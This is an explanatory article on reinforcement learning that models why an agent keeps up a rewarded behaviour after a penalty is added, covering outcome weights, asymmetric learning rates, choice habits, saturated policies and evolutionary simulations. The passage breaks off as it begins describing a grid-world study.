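# Persistence of rewarded behaviour after penalties in learning agents, and the weighting of reward against punishment

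## What it means for a rewarded behaviour to persist after a penalty

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, something good or bad follows, and the agent becomes more or less likely to act that way again. The agent can be a rat, a person or a computer program. Psychologists began studying this process in animals in the late nineteenth century, computer scientists later wrote algorithms for it, and neuroscientists then looked for it in the brain. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these fields use the term for overlapping but different things. The topic here is what happens when an agent has learned a rewarded behaviour and a penalty then starts to follow it.

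Suppose an agent can either press a button or wait on each trial. Waiting earns nothing and each press earns 1 point, so after enough trials the agent presses almost every time. Then each press starts to bring a 2-point penalty as well as the 1 point it earns. Pressing now leaves the agent a point worse off than waiting, so it should stop. Whether it stops, and how soon, depends on how it learns.

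### The learning rule in numbers

The point earned is a reward, an outcome that counts in favour of the action before it, and the 2 points lost are a penalty (psychologists usually say "punishment"), which counts against the action. Most computer models represent the two as numbers of opposite sign. In *Opponent Brain Systems for Reward and Punishment Learning*, Palminteri and Pessiglione see no reason in the algorithms why the reward term should not be negative, so a press under the new rules has an outcome of 1 − 2 = −1. However, a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, which is one reason to suspect that a separate system in the brain handles punishments.

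A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With one situation and two actions, the agent's policy is a single number, the probability that it presses. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly. The simpler kind used here keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, called its value, and works out the policy from those estimates.

Values change through prediction errors. A prediction error is the outcome received minus the outcome expected, so it is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. The delta rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

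new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The learning rate lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent never learns, and at 1 it believes only the latest outcome. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, present this as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, after the two psychologists who used it to model conditioning in animals. They pair it with a choice rule called softmax, under which the agent mostly picks the action with the higher value but sometimes picks the other. For two actions it reads:

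chance of pressing = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of pressing − value of waiting)))

The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choices follow values. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as β grows it almost always takes the better-looking option. (Some authors turn the parameter upside down and call it the temperature, which causes a fair amount of confusion.)

Suppose the agent has fully learned the old rules, so the value of pressing is 1 and the value of waiting is 0. Let the learning rate be 0.2 and β be 3. The penalty arrives, and the agent happens to press on each of the next three trials.

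| Trial | Value of pressing | Chance of pressing | Outcome | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 95% | −1 | −2.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 86% | −1 | −1.60 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 70% | −1 | −1.28 | 0.02 |

After three losses in a row, the chance of another press is still about 52%. This agent gives gains and losses equal weight and has no habits. It persists for a few trials only because its estimate is an average over past experience, which was good. A handful of presses after the penalty begins is therefore not evidence of a bias towards reward. The interesting cases are those where an agent persists for longer than this.

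The delta-rule agent in the example learns about pressing only by pressing. If it had waited on the third trial, the value would have stayed at 0.28. It also can't use advance information about a penalty. A person who reads on the screen that each press now carries a 2-point penalty can work out the new payoff and stop before losing anything. The agent stores only one number for pressing, and it has to press and be penalised before that number falls. Researchers call such agents model-free. Model-based agents, in contrast, know something about how actions lead to outcomes and can use that knowledge to plan.

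### Withdrawing a reward, reversing the options, adding a penalty

An environment can turn against a learned behaviour in several ways, and writers on persistence do not always keep them apart.

In extinction, the reward stops and pressing is not penalised. The response gradually declines. Prediction errors are negative at first because the agent expects a point and gets zero.

In a reversal, the better and the worse option swap places. For example, pressing the left of two buttons earns points at first, but after some training only the right one does. Izquierdo, Brigman and colleagues (2016), in *The neural basis of reversal learning*, count reversal tasks among the most widely used tests of cognitive flexibility. An agent that keeps pressing the left button misses the points available from the right one. Some versions also take points away. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation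 between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, describe a task in which every choice wins or loses 10 points, and an option that wins 83% of the time for twelve trials wins only 17% of the time for the next twelve. The old choice then brings more losses, but it also brings fewer wins, and the other option has become better. A slow switch could therefore mean trouble with the losses, with the missing wins or with finding the alternative.

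The button that gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2 is a different case, because every press still brings the reward. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) makes this distinction for laboratory animals. In extinction, the animal has to learn that its response no longer brings the reward, while under punishment the response still brings the reward but also something aversive. The paper is concerned with drug use, where people usually quit because of the drug's negative consequences while they could still get it, and seldom because it has run out.

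In the strict sense, "persistence after penalties" means that an agent continues a response that still earns its reward but now also brings a penalty. Extinction and reversal can tell us something about how agents drop old behaviour, but neither combines a continuing reward with a new penalty, which should reveal how the agent weighs the two.

"Penalty" is better defined by what the environment does, such as taking 2 points for each press, than by how the agent responds. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, use "punisher" only for events that suppress behaviour, so a shock too weak to change anything does not qualify. That convention is reasonable, but applying it to penalties would rule out persistence by definition, since an event that left the behaviour unchanged would not count as a penalty.

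A penalty also has to depend on the response. If the agent lost 2 points every ten seconds whatever it did, it would lose as much by waiting as by pressing and would have no reason to stop. An animal shocked on such a schedule might still press less out of general fear, but Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues treat that as a separate kind of learning.

Punishment can be hard to distinguish from extinction when the penalty is the loss of something pleasant, which psychologists call negative punishment. A child who gets dessert every evening except when he shouts at the table is under negative punishment, because his shouting removes the dessert. If the family gives up desserts altogether, his shouting no longer affects whether he gets one. Losing money or points also usually counts as negative punishment, whereas a shock is positive punishment because it adds something unpleasant.

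### What "weighting reward above punishment" can mean

At least three different properties can lead people to say that an agent "cares more about reward than punishment", though they speak as if there were only one. Each property appears in a different place in the equations.

On the most literal reading, the behaviour persists because the agent undervalues the penalty. An outcome weight is the factor by which an agent multiplies a reward or a penalty before learning from it. The agent in the table used a weight of 1 for both. If the weight on penalties is lowered to 0.25, the 2-point loss shrinks to half a point, and a penalised press registers as 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. More information would not help, because the weighted outcome of pressing is still positive.

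An agent can also count a loss at its full value but learn from it slowly. Sugawara and Katahira model this with asymmetric learning rates, one for prediction errors of zero or above and one for those below zero. When the rate for positive errors is higher, the agent has a positivity bias, meaning that its estimate changes more after a better-than-expected outcome than after one that is worse than expected by the same amount.

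A positivity bias differs from a low weight on penalties, because a prediction error and an outcome can have opposite signs. Someone who expects to lose 2 points but loses only 1 has a positive prediction error despite the penalty. Palminteri and Pessiglione describe learning tasks with pairs of symbols that only ever lose a point or lose nothing. Each trial without a loss produces a positive prediction error, and an agent with a positivity bias would learn quickly from it.

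The remaining possibility has nothing to do with outcomes. Agents may simply tend to repeat what they did recently. Modellers capture this with a choice trace, a number for each option that rises when the agent chooses the option and fades when it does not:

new trace = old trace + decay rate × (1 if chosen, 0 if not − old trace)

This update has the same form as the delta rule but contains no reward or penalty. The trace, multiplied by a factor that sets the strength of the tendency to repeat choices, enters the softmax alongside the values. With a decay rate of 1, only the last choice counts; with a lower rate, a long run of presses builds up a tendency to press again that fades gradually. This mechanism is the closest thing in these models to a habit in the ordinary sense. Wilson and Collins call it a choice kernel, and others call it stickiness or perseverance.

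The three agents can look identical on the first trial after the penalty begins. Each agent starts with a value of 1 for pressing, as before.

- With a penalty weight of 0.25 and the usual learning rate of 0.2, the prediction error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the value falls to 0.9.
- With equal weights but a learning rate of only 0.05 for negative errors, the prediction error is the full −2 and the value again falls to 0.9.
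- With equal weights, equal rates and a choice trace, the value falls to 0.6, as it did in the table. But if a long run of presses has brought the trace for pressing to 1 and left the trace for waiting at 0, a strength of 0.9 makes up the difference.

All three agents now press with a probability of about 94%, compared with 86% for the plain agent in the table. An observer who saw only this trial could not tell them apart, even though the low-weight agent's value for pressing is moving towards +0.5 and the slow learner's towards −1. Researchers have the same problem with real data, because they have to infer the parameters from choices.

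Some related terms are easy to confuse. Perseveration means continuing with a response after it has stopped being the better one. The term describes behaviour that any of the three agents above may show, so finding perseveration does not establish that a choice trace is causing it. "Reinforcement sensitivity" in the modelling literature often means something close to β. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, for instance, uses it to mean the degree to which a person's reinforcement history drives their choices. Lowering it reduces the influence of gains and losses together, without favouring either. This usage is also distinct from reinforcement sensitivity theory, an account of personality based on separate approach and avoidance systems.

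An agent may also persist because it lacks contingency knowledge, the knowledge of which action causes which outcome. If it has a dozen buttons and points disappear only after a delay, it could weigh losses fully, learn from them quickly, have no strong habits, and still keep pressing the button that loses it points. An observer could mistake this for indifference to punishment, which needs a quite different remedy.

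### Errors of acting and errors of holding back

Experimenters often measure insensitivity to punishment by counting mistakes. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (De Brito, Viding and colleagues, 2013) uses a typical task. Numbers appear on a screen one at a time. Four of them win points if the participant responds and four lose points, and participants have to learn which are which by trial and error. Responding to a losing number is a passive avoidance error, also called a commission error, and failing to respond to a winning number is an omission error.

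Someone who orders the oysters again at a restaurant where they have twice made him ill commits a passive avoidance error, because he could have avoided the penalty by not ordering them. If he also refuses the soup, which has been good every time, he commits an omission error. Both counts are needed to judge how well someone learns from punishment, because a person who never responds to anything makes no passive avoidance errors but every possible omission error.

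In De Brito and colleagues' task, each number either wins or loses points, so the correct response is always clear. It is harder to judge a press that does both. A press that earns 1 point is an error if it also loses 2, but if it loses only half a point, it still yields a net gain and the agent is right to continue. Persistence under a penalty is a mistake only when the penalty outweighs the reward, and experiments with food and electric shock, or with a drug and its consequences, have no common unit for comparing the two.

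The question is whether agents that weight reward far above punishment continue a rewarded behaviour once a penalty outweighs its reward, and for how long. If they do, the reason also matters. They may undervalue the penalty, learn slowly from bad outcomes or act out of habit, and a larger penalty, more experience or a break in routine would not work equally well in each case.

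## What the learning equations predict

The button-presser is simple enough that much of its behaviour can be worked out with algebra. Some biases only delay the point at which the agent stops, and others can keep it pressing indefinitely. As before, each press earns 1 point, waiting earns nothing, the new penalty takes away 2 points and β is 3. A softmax agent always has some chance of pressing, so "persisting" here means that pressing keeps a higher value than waiting.

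### Counting a penalty at less than its size

Let R be the reward and P the penalty. When both follow every press, the agent learns from a single number, weight on reward × R − weight on penalty × P. That number is the same on every trial, so the delta rule carries the value of pressing towards it and leaves it there. Waiting is worth 0. The agent therefore persists for good whenever

weight on reward × R > weight on penalty × P

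With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, an agent presses on most trials only if it weights penalties less than half as much as rewards. An agent that counts penalties at a quarter of their size ends with a value of +0.5 for pressing and presses on 82% of trials. At a weight of 0.4 it presses on 65%, and at 0.6 the value is −0.2 and it presses on 35%.

A large enough penalty will still stop the agent, unless the weight on penalties is exactly zero. At a weight of 0.25, the break-even penalty is 4 points, and any larger penalty stops the agent. An experimenter could measure the weight by raising the penalty until the agent stops.

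The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Doubling both weights doubles every value, which has the same effect on choices as doubling β.

People seem to weight gains and losses unequally in at least one experiment. In *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* (Huys, Cools and colleagues, 2011), 46 volunteers learned by trial and error which mushrooms to collect, for gains and losses of 20 euro cents. Giving the model separate weights for gains and losses improved its fit more than giving it separate learning rates did, and the estimated weight was significantly higher for gains than for losses. After a loss, volunteers repeated the response about as often as not. Huys and colleagues point out that this figure could mislead, because it depends on how often people repeat their choices anyway. Each response brought either a gain or a loss, so the experiment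 supports unequal weights but doesn't test the threshold.

When the reward is withdrawn from an agent that gives penalties zero weight, the value it assigns to pressing still falls, because a missing reward is worse than expected even though it isn't a penalty. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value goes from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, exactly as it would for an agent that weighs penalties fully. It ends at 0, the same as waiting, and any small gain available elsewhere then draws the agent away. A test that only withdraws the reward would therefore not detect that the agent ignores penalties.

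### Learning slowly from a certain penalty

Suppose instead that the agent counts every outcome at full value but has a low learning rate for negative prediction errors, a⁻. A press used to be worth +1 and now always yields −1. The gap between the estimate and the truth starts at 2, and each press closes a fraction a⁻ of what remains. After n presses the value is

−1 + 2 × (1 − a⁻)ⁿ

This reaches zero when half the gap has gone, after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − a⁻) presses.

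| Learning rate for negative errors | Presses before the value reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.05 | 13.5 |
| 0.01 | 69 |

In whole presses, that is 7 at a rate of 0.1 and 69 at 0.01. The number of trials is a little higher because the agent sometimes waits. At a rate of 0.1 and a β of 3, seven presses take about nine trials on average.

The learning rate for positive errors does not appear in the formula because, when the penalty is certain, the estimate stays above −1 as it falls and every error is negative. An agent with a positive rate of 0.9 and a negative rate of 0.1 therefore gives up at the same point as one with 0.1 for both, even though the first has a strong positivity bias and the second has none.

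Bigger penalties shorten the delay here too. If the penalty is 10 points, each press yields −9, and the value estimate of an agent with a negative rate of 0.1 reaches zero after one press. With a negative rate of 0.01, it takes 11 presses.

So a low learning rate for bad outcomes delays the change but doesn't prevent it. If an experiment stopped after 50 penalised presses, the agent with a learning rate of 0.01 would still prefer to press, and would look much like an agent that undervalues penalties. Running the experiment for longer could distinguish the two.

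The delay in stopping becomes permanent only if the negative learning rate is exactly zero. *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence* includes a model with this rate fixed at 0, because the fitted rates were very small and the fitting procedure could not recover them reliably. A learner with a rate of exactly zero would keep pressing even after the reward had stopped, unlike the penalty-blind agent. But a rate too small to estimate reliably in one experiment may still be above zero, and a learner with such a rate would eventually stop.

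### Learning slowly from an uncertain penalty

That result depends heavily on the penalty being certain. If the 2-point penalty follows only 80% of presses, a press yields +1 20% of the time and −1 otherwise. The average is −0.6, so waiting is still clearly better.

Call the agent's estimate V and the probability of a good outcome p. A good outcome raises the estimate by a⁺ × (1 − V), where a⁺ is the learning rate for positive errors, and a bad one lowers it by a⁻ × (1 + V). The rises and falls cancel on average when

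a⁺ × p × (1 − V) = a⁻ × (1 − p) × (1 + V)

Solving for V gives the resting value:

V = (a⁺p − a⁻(1 − p)) / (a⁺p + a⁻(1 − p))

If the two learning rates are equal, they cancel and V is 2p − 1, the true average. With a⁺ at 0.5, a⁻ at 0.1 and p at 0.2, V is (0.10 − 0.08) / (0.10 + 0.08), or about +0.11, although the true average is −0.6. The agent therefore rates a losing button above waiting, even with full experience of that button.

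| Share of presses penalised | True average | Resting value at rates 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0 | +0.67 |
| 70% | −0.4 | +0.36 |
| 80% | −0.6 | +0.11 |
| 90% | −0.8 | −0.29 |
| 100% | −1.0 | −1.00 |

The resting value is above zero whenever a⁺/a⁻ is greater than (1 − p)/p, the odds against a good outcome. An agent that learns five times faster from good surprises than from bad ones therefore keeps pressing unless the penalty follows more than five presses in six. If every press is penalised, the bias has no effect, because there are no good outcomes to over-learn from, and the agent gives up after 7 presses. The same agent might never give up a button penalised 80% of the time, so making the penalty reliable would be a better way to stop it than waiting.

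The ratio of the rates sets the resting value, and their absolute size sets how far the estimate fluctuates around it. With rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the fluctuations are large. One good outcome raises the estimate from 0.11 to 0.56, and eight bad ones in a row lower it from 0.11 to about −0.5. After a run of bad outcomes the agent mostly waits, and while it waits it learns nothing that could raise the estimate again. Allowing for this, it presses on about 40% of trials in the long run, compared with about 13% for an agent with both rates at 0.1. Rates of 0.05 and 0.01 have the same ratio but produce smaller fluctuations, and the agent presses on about 57% of trials. The claim should therefore be that the behaviour "may persist for good", because the average estimate stays on the wrong side of zero but the amount of pressing this produces depends on the other settings.

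### The same rule as a taste for risk

Computer scientists also proposed unequal learning rates, as a way to control risk. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average outcome, but engineers often want an agent that also avoids wide variation in outcomes. In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed building this caution into the learning rule. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule as multiplying positive prediction errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, where κ is between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the agent cautious because negative errors count for more.

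The agent with rates of 0.5 and 0.1 fits this scheme, with an overall learning rate of 0.3 and a κ of −2/3. It is strongly risk-seeking, and prefers pressing, a gamble that loses on average, to waiting, which always yields zero. With a κ of +2/3, the bias reverses, and the agent refuses a button that wins 80% of the time because it values the press at −0.11 when the true average is +0.6.

Some human data are consistent with this. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* cites a 2012 finding by Niv and colleagues that people whose negative learning rate was higher than their positive one learned to avoid risk, while people with the opposite pattern learned to seek it.

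For some time it was unclear what a two-rate learner computes. Delétang and colleagues observed that its policies are sensitive to risk but have no formal link to the free energy, a standard way of valuing a gamble that takes its variability into account. In *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025) prove that when such a learner faces the same gamble repeatedly, its estimate converges to a quantity called an expectile, provided that the learning rates shrink in a suitable way over time. An expectile is the point at which the average shortfall below it is a fixed multiple of the average excess above it, and the mean is the case where that multiple is one. For the press, the average excess over 0.11 is 0.2 × 0.89, or about 0.18, and the average shortfall is 0.8 × 1.11, or about 0.89. The shortfall is five times as large, which offsets the fivefold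 difference in learning rates.

Expectiles can also be interpreted in terms of beliefs. The true odds of a good outcome are 1 to 4, but the biased agent values the press exactly as an unbiased agent would if it thought the odds were 5 to 4. An observer could easily mistake the bias for a false belief about how often the penalty comes.

A more general rule passes each prediction error through a curve before the agent learns from it. Having separate learning rates for positive and negative errors is the special case in which the curve is two straight lines that meet at zero. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) proves that a multi-step version of this method converges. With suitable curves, the agents also reproduce features of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. The method fitted human choices significantly better than the standard rule.

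Modellers still use the 2002 version. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) used it as the baseline for a reversal task with 386 participants. The paper's automated search found models that fitted somewhat better, so two learning rates probably don't fully explain behaviour even in this task.

The bias can sometimes help. Suppose two options give 1 point with probabilities of 10% and 20%, and otherwise nothing. An agent with equal learning rates learns values of 0.10 and 0.20, which are easy to confuse. If a⁺ is five times a⁻, the values are 0.36 and 0.56, and the wider gap makes the better option easier to pick. *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, a 2010 conference abstract that was not peer reviewed, reports this pattern. The agent that learned more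 from gains did best when both options rarely gave a reward, and the agent that learned more from losses did best when they gave one 80% and 90% of the time. *Three heads are better than two* cautions that the mathematical result concerns long-run behaviour, while performance in a real task also depends on the early trials. Researchers have since let learning rates evolve in simulation to see which ones survive.

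The biased agent ranks the options correctly in both of those cases because, as Bellini and colleagues show, an expectile always ranks one gamble above another if the first is more likely to reach every level of payoff. Unequal rates can therefore make an agent prefer a bad gamble to a safe alternative, but they can't make it prefer a button that wins 20% of the time to one that wins 80%, once it has tried both often enough.

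### Why a penalty has no fixed zero

So far penalties have been negative numbers, but in standard reinforcement learning the position of zero often has no effect on behaviour. Adding 2 to every outcome in the press example makes a penalised press yield +1 and waiting yield +2. Both values rise by 2, so the difference between them, which is all the softmax depends on, stays the same. If the agent's starting estimates also rise by 2, it behaves exactly as before, even though no outcome is negative any more.

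The same holds for tasks that go on indefinitely. An agent usually discounts later rewards, multiplying each one by a fraction γ for every step of delay. Adding a constant c to every reward then adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every action in every situation. If c is 2 and γ is 0.9, every value rises by 20 and the ranking of actions stays the same. In tasks that always last the same number of steps, every course of action gains the same total.

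Tasks that the agent can end early are the exception. Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best behaviour in these tasks, because the agent collects the constant more times in a longer episode. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the exit. Leaving in 3 steps is worth 7 and leaving in 10 steps is worth 0, so the agent should leave quickly. If 2 points are added to every step, leaving in 3 steps is worth 13 and leaving in 10 is worth 20, so the agent should take longer.

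The condition about starting estimates also matters. *Why do valence asymmetries emerge in value learning?* describes simulated learners that distinguished two winning options more sharply than two losing ones, even though they had a single learning rate and the payoffs looked symmetric. A likely reason is that a learner drops a losing option as soon as its estimate falls below the other's, so the two estimates stay close together. An unbiased agent can therefore appear insensitive to losses because of the order in which it samples its options.

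An agent that treats reward and punishment differently needs a reference point, a level above which an outcome counts as good. The two kinds of bias use different reference points. Outcome weights need an external zero, which the designer or experimenter supplies. For example, the agent that counts penalties at a quarter of their size will press when pressing brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2 and waiting brings nothing. If 2 points are added to the total for each option, so that pressing earns 1 point and waiting earns 2, the agent waits, because there is no longer a penalty for it to discount. An agent with equal weights would correctly wait in both versions, so the biased agent goes wrong only in the version with a penalty.

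An agent with unequal learning rates compares each outcome with its own expectation, which moves with the outcomes. Bellini and colleagues note that adding a constant to every outcome raises the expectile by that constant. If the 80% penalty becomes a bonus for waiting in the same way, this agent still overrates the press by the same amount. Rewarding restraint is therefore a good remedy for an agent that undervalues penalties, but it helps one that learns too little from disappointment only if the bonus also makes waiting better than before. This difference can be used to tell the two agents apart without fitting a model.

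### Persistence with equal weights and equal rates

An agent can also persist for a long time without any bias against penalties. This can happen, for example, in agents that adjust their policy directly instead of working it out from values. A common method, the policy gradient, makes an action more likely if it did better than a baseline and less likely if it did worse. The difference is called the advantage. Adding a constant to every reward shifts a baseline that tracks the average by the same amount, so the advantage stays the same. The constant also cancels in the normalised advantages used to train language models.

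Let a single number θ, the logit, set the probability of pressing, π = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Pressing yields −1 and waiting yields 0. Averaged over all the trials that could happen, the policy gradient changes θ at a rate of −π(1 − π). When π is close to 1 the second factor is close to zero, and the policy barely moves. Researchers call such a policy saturated. Since π itself changes at π(1 − π) times the rate of θ, the time it takes to fall from a starting probability π₀ to 50% is

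1/(1 − π₀) − 1/π₀ + 2 ln(π₀/(1 − π₀))

The probability of pressing takes about 13 units of time to fall to 0.50 from 0.90, about 108 from 0.99, and about 1,013 from 0.999. One unit is one update at a step size of 1, or ten updates at a step size of 0.1. The time is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − π₀), so it grows about tenfold each time the starting probability of waiting, 1 − π₀, falls by a factor of ten. Climbing from 0.50 to 0.99 while each press earned +1 would have taken the same 108 units. The agent therefore unlearns as fast as it learned, and longer training prolongs unlearning only because it raises the probability from which the fall begins.

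The reason is that the agent rarely waits, so it has few outcomes to compare with those of pressing. Suppose the baseline is the agent's own average outcome and it presses on 99% of trials. A press then does only 0.01 worse than average, while a wait does 0.99 better, so about 99% of the expected change in θ comes from the 1% of trials on which the agent waits. This affects value-based agents less, because each penalised press lowers the value of pressing by the full prediction error times the learning rate. The first agent in the press example, which began by pressing on 95% of trials, had therefore almost lost its preference after three presses.

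If the reward is withdrawn so that pressing and waiting both yield nothing, the expected gradient is zero and a saturated policy stays at 99% pressing. This happens because the policy gradient compares the actions' current rewards, not past ones. If each press carried an effort penalty of even 0.1 points, the probability of pressing would fall to 50%, but only after about 1,080 units.

An unbiased value learner can also learn more slowly as it gains experience. If the agent estimates the value of pressing by averaging every outcome so far, its learning rate shrinks as 1/n. After 100 presses at +1, it takes another 100 at −1 to bring the average down to zero. This is sensible in a stable environment. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) examines why fitting constant learning rates to such a learner's choices tends to show a positivity bias. Compared with an agent whose learning rates are equal and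 constant, an agent switches between actions less often if it has a positivity bias or if its rates are unbiased but fall over time. A model that allows for bias but not for falling rates will therefore show a bias in either case.

The choice trace can also make pressing persist when the agent weights reward and punishment equally. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, write the trace's strength as φ. Once the value of pressing has reached −1, β times the difference in values is 3 in favour of not pressing. A trace with the earlier strength of 0.9 is too weak to offset this, so it delays the change and then fades. A much stronger trace can sustain itself, because each press renews it. For a trace that fades slowly, this begins at a φ of about 6.5. At a φ of 7, the agent keeps pressing on 97% of trials even though it correctly estimates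 how bad pressing is.

Without a penalty, the values no longer weigh against pressing, and a φ above 2 is enough for the habit to sustain itself. A strong habit should therefore survive the loss of the reward more easily than it survives a penalty. If pressing persists because the agent undervalues the penalty, the reverse should be true.

A habit and a positivity bias are easy to mistake for each other in choice data. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* treats unequal learning rates as a rival explanation for repeated actions. *Three heads are better than two* includes a choice trace because repetition could distort the estimated learning rates.

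A last symmetric cause arises only in tasks with several steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for such tasks, values an action by its immediate reward plus the best estimated value available afterwards. Picking the best of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high, and the estimate for a response that is no longer rewarded is too high. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (2026) derives separate limits on how long overestimates and underestimates can last, and the limit for overestimates can shrink more slowly. These are worst-case limits, so an actual agent need not show the difference. The button-presser's task has only one step, so this cause would not affect it.

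### Matching mechanisms to tests

Extinction, reversal and an added penalty should affect the mechanisms differently because the mechanisms respond to different features of the outcome. In the table, reversal means that the old option yields nothing and the alternative now yields 1 point. If the old option also lost points, an agent with a low weight on penalties would switch a little late, but it would still switch because the alternative earns points.

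"Normal" means as fast as an agent with equal weights, equal and constant learning rates and no habit. "Permanent" means that the preference for the old response persists, at least on average, however much more experience the agent gets.

A low weight on penalties is the only mechanism that makes behaviour persist after penalties without also delaying extinction or reversal. A delay on all three tests is much less informative, since slow learning from bad outcomes, long experience and habit can each produce it. For the same reason, reversal experiments alone can't show that an agent undervalues punishment.

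| Mechanism | Extinction | Reversal | Penalty added to a continuing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight on penalties | Normal | Normal | Permanent if the weighted reward exceeds the weighted penalty; otherwise delayed |
| Low learning rate for negative errors, certain penalty | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed |
| Low learning rate for negative errors, uncertain penalty | Delayed | Delayed | Permanent if a⁺/a⁻ exceeds the odds against a good outcome; otherwise delayed |
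| Learning rate that shrinks with experience | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed |
| Saturated policy | Permanent if pressing costs nothing; otherwise delayed | Delayed | Delayed |
| Choice trace | Delayed; permanent if strong | Delayed; permanent if very strong | Delayed; permanent if very strong |

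## Experiments with simulated agents

The learning equations predict what an agent with given settings will do. Simulations can also show which settings an agent is likely to end up with, and whether the same predictions hold for neural networks, which adjust thousands of numbers instead of one value per button.

### Which biases evolve

Hoxha and colleagues tested whether natural selection would favour a positivity bias or a tendency to repeat choices. Each of their 1,000 simulated agents made 160 choices between two options, and each choice won or lost 1 point. Agents saw only the outcome of the option they chose. Five inherited numbers determined each agent's behaviour: the two learning rates, β, and the decay rate and strength of the choice trace. The program then ranked the agents by how often they had chosen the better option. The bottom 5% left no descendants, the top 5% left two each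 and the rest left one. The researchers ran this for 200 generations and repeated the simulation 100 times for each environment, usually from random starting values. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint. *PNAS* published the work in September 2025, with the same conclusions in the abstract.

In the standard environment, one option won 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the agents met a new pair of options every 20 trials. The population evolved a positivity bias in all 100 runs. The bias also evolved in every run when the options were easier or harder to tell apart, and when the agents had more or less time with each pair.

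Hoxha and colleagues attribute this to noise cancellation. They argue that the bias raises the estimate for the better option and lowers it for the worse one, so random outcomes are less likely to mislead the agent. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the long run a positivity bias raises both estimates. If the positive learning rate is twice the negative one, the estimates settle at about +0.71 and −0.20, a gap of 0.91. An unbiased agent's estimates settle at +0.50 and −0.50, a wider gap of 1.00.

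The early trials probably matter more. An agent with a high positive learning rate quickly settles on an option that has paid, and a low negative rate keeps it there after a loss. If the agent values the better option at 0.5, a single loss lowers that estimate by 0.15 at a negative rate of 0.1, but by 0.75 at a rate of 0.5. Because the better option loses on one trial in four, an agent that switched after every loss would do badly. Consistent with this, the evolved difference between the two rates averaged 0.40 with five trials per pair of options, but only 0.15 with 80.

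The exception among the stable environments was a rich one, where the options won 45% and 95% of the time. There, 64% of runs ended with a negativity bias, though a very small one. In a poor environment, with options at 5% and 55%, every run produced a positivity bias, and the difference between the learning rates averaged 0.52. This agrees with the 2010 conference abstract *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, which Cazé and van der Meer followed with a journal article in 2013. In both poor and rich environments, agents do better when they learn more from the rarer outcome, so agents that evolve among frequent losses learn relatively little from each loss.

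Hoxha and colleagues also ran environments with one, seven or 31 reversals during the 160 trials. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with a positivity bias.

| Timing of reversals | 1 reversal | 7 reversals | 31 reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Fixed intervals with random variation | 84% | 52% | 0% |
| Equally likely on every trial (average number) | 100% | 84% | 0% |

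With 31 reversals in 160 trials, the options swap about every five trials. An agent that values an option at 0.5 and has a negative rate of 0.1 needs four losses in a row before its estimate falls below zero, and by then the options are about to swap back. At a rate of 0.5, one loss is enough. With only one reversal, slow learning hurts the agent once in the 160 trials and helps it the rest of the time. Simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates* show a similar pattern: agents with lower negative rates tended to earn more in a stable environment and those with higher rates in a volatile one, while the positive rate made less difference.

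The tendency to repeat choices, by contrast, did not evolve in any run in the nine environments with reversals. Agents instead evolved a growing tendency to switch after choosing the same option many times. Hoxha and colleagues suggest that this helps an agent anticipate the next reversal. That makes sense when a reversal comes every 20 trials, where the average strength of the trace reached −17 on a scale that ends at −20. But a weaker tendency to switch, averaging −4.4, evolved even when a reversal was equally likely on every trial and so could not be anticipated. In that case, switching may help the agent notice that the other option has improved.

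Even without reversals, a habit of repeating choices evolved reliably only under some conditions, such as when agents had 80 trials with each pair of options. The habit never evolved when the population started with a positivity bias. Repetition helps only once the agent has found the better option, and an agent with a positivity bias is already slow to leave that option.

A moderate positivity bias is therefore a reasonable adaptation to a world that seldom changes, even though it delays the response when the world does change. The simulations did not test whether evolution would also favour undervaluing penalties, because the agents had no separate weights for gains and losses, and each reversal improved the alternative as well as worsening the old choice.

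### Taking away a distorted reward

In the preprint *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) trained neural-network agents in small grid worlds, where they earned a reward for reaching a goal. The agents learned by PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Prasad distorted their learning in seven ways, each a rough analogue of a psychiatric disorder.

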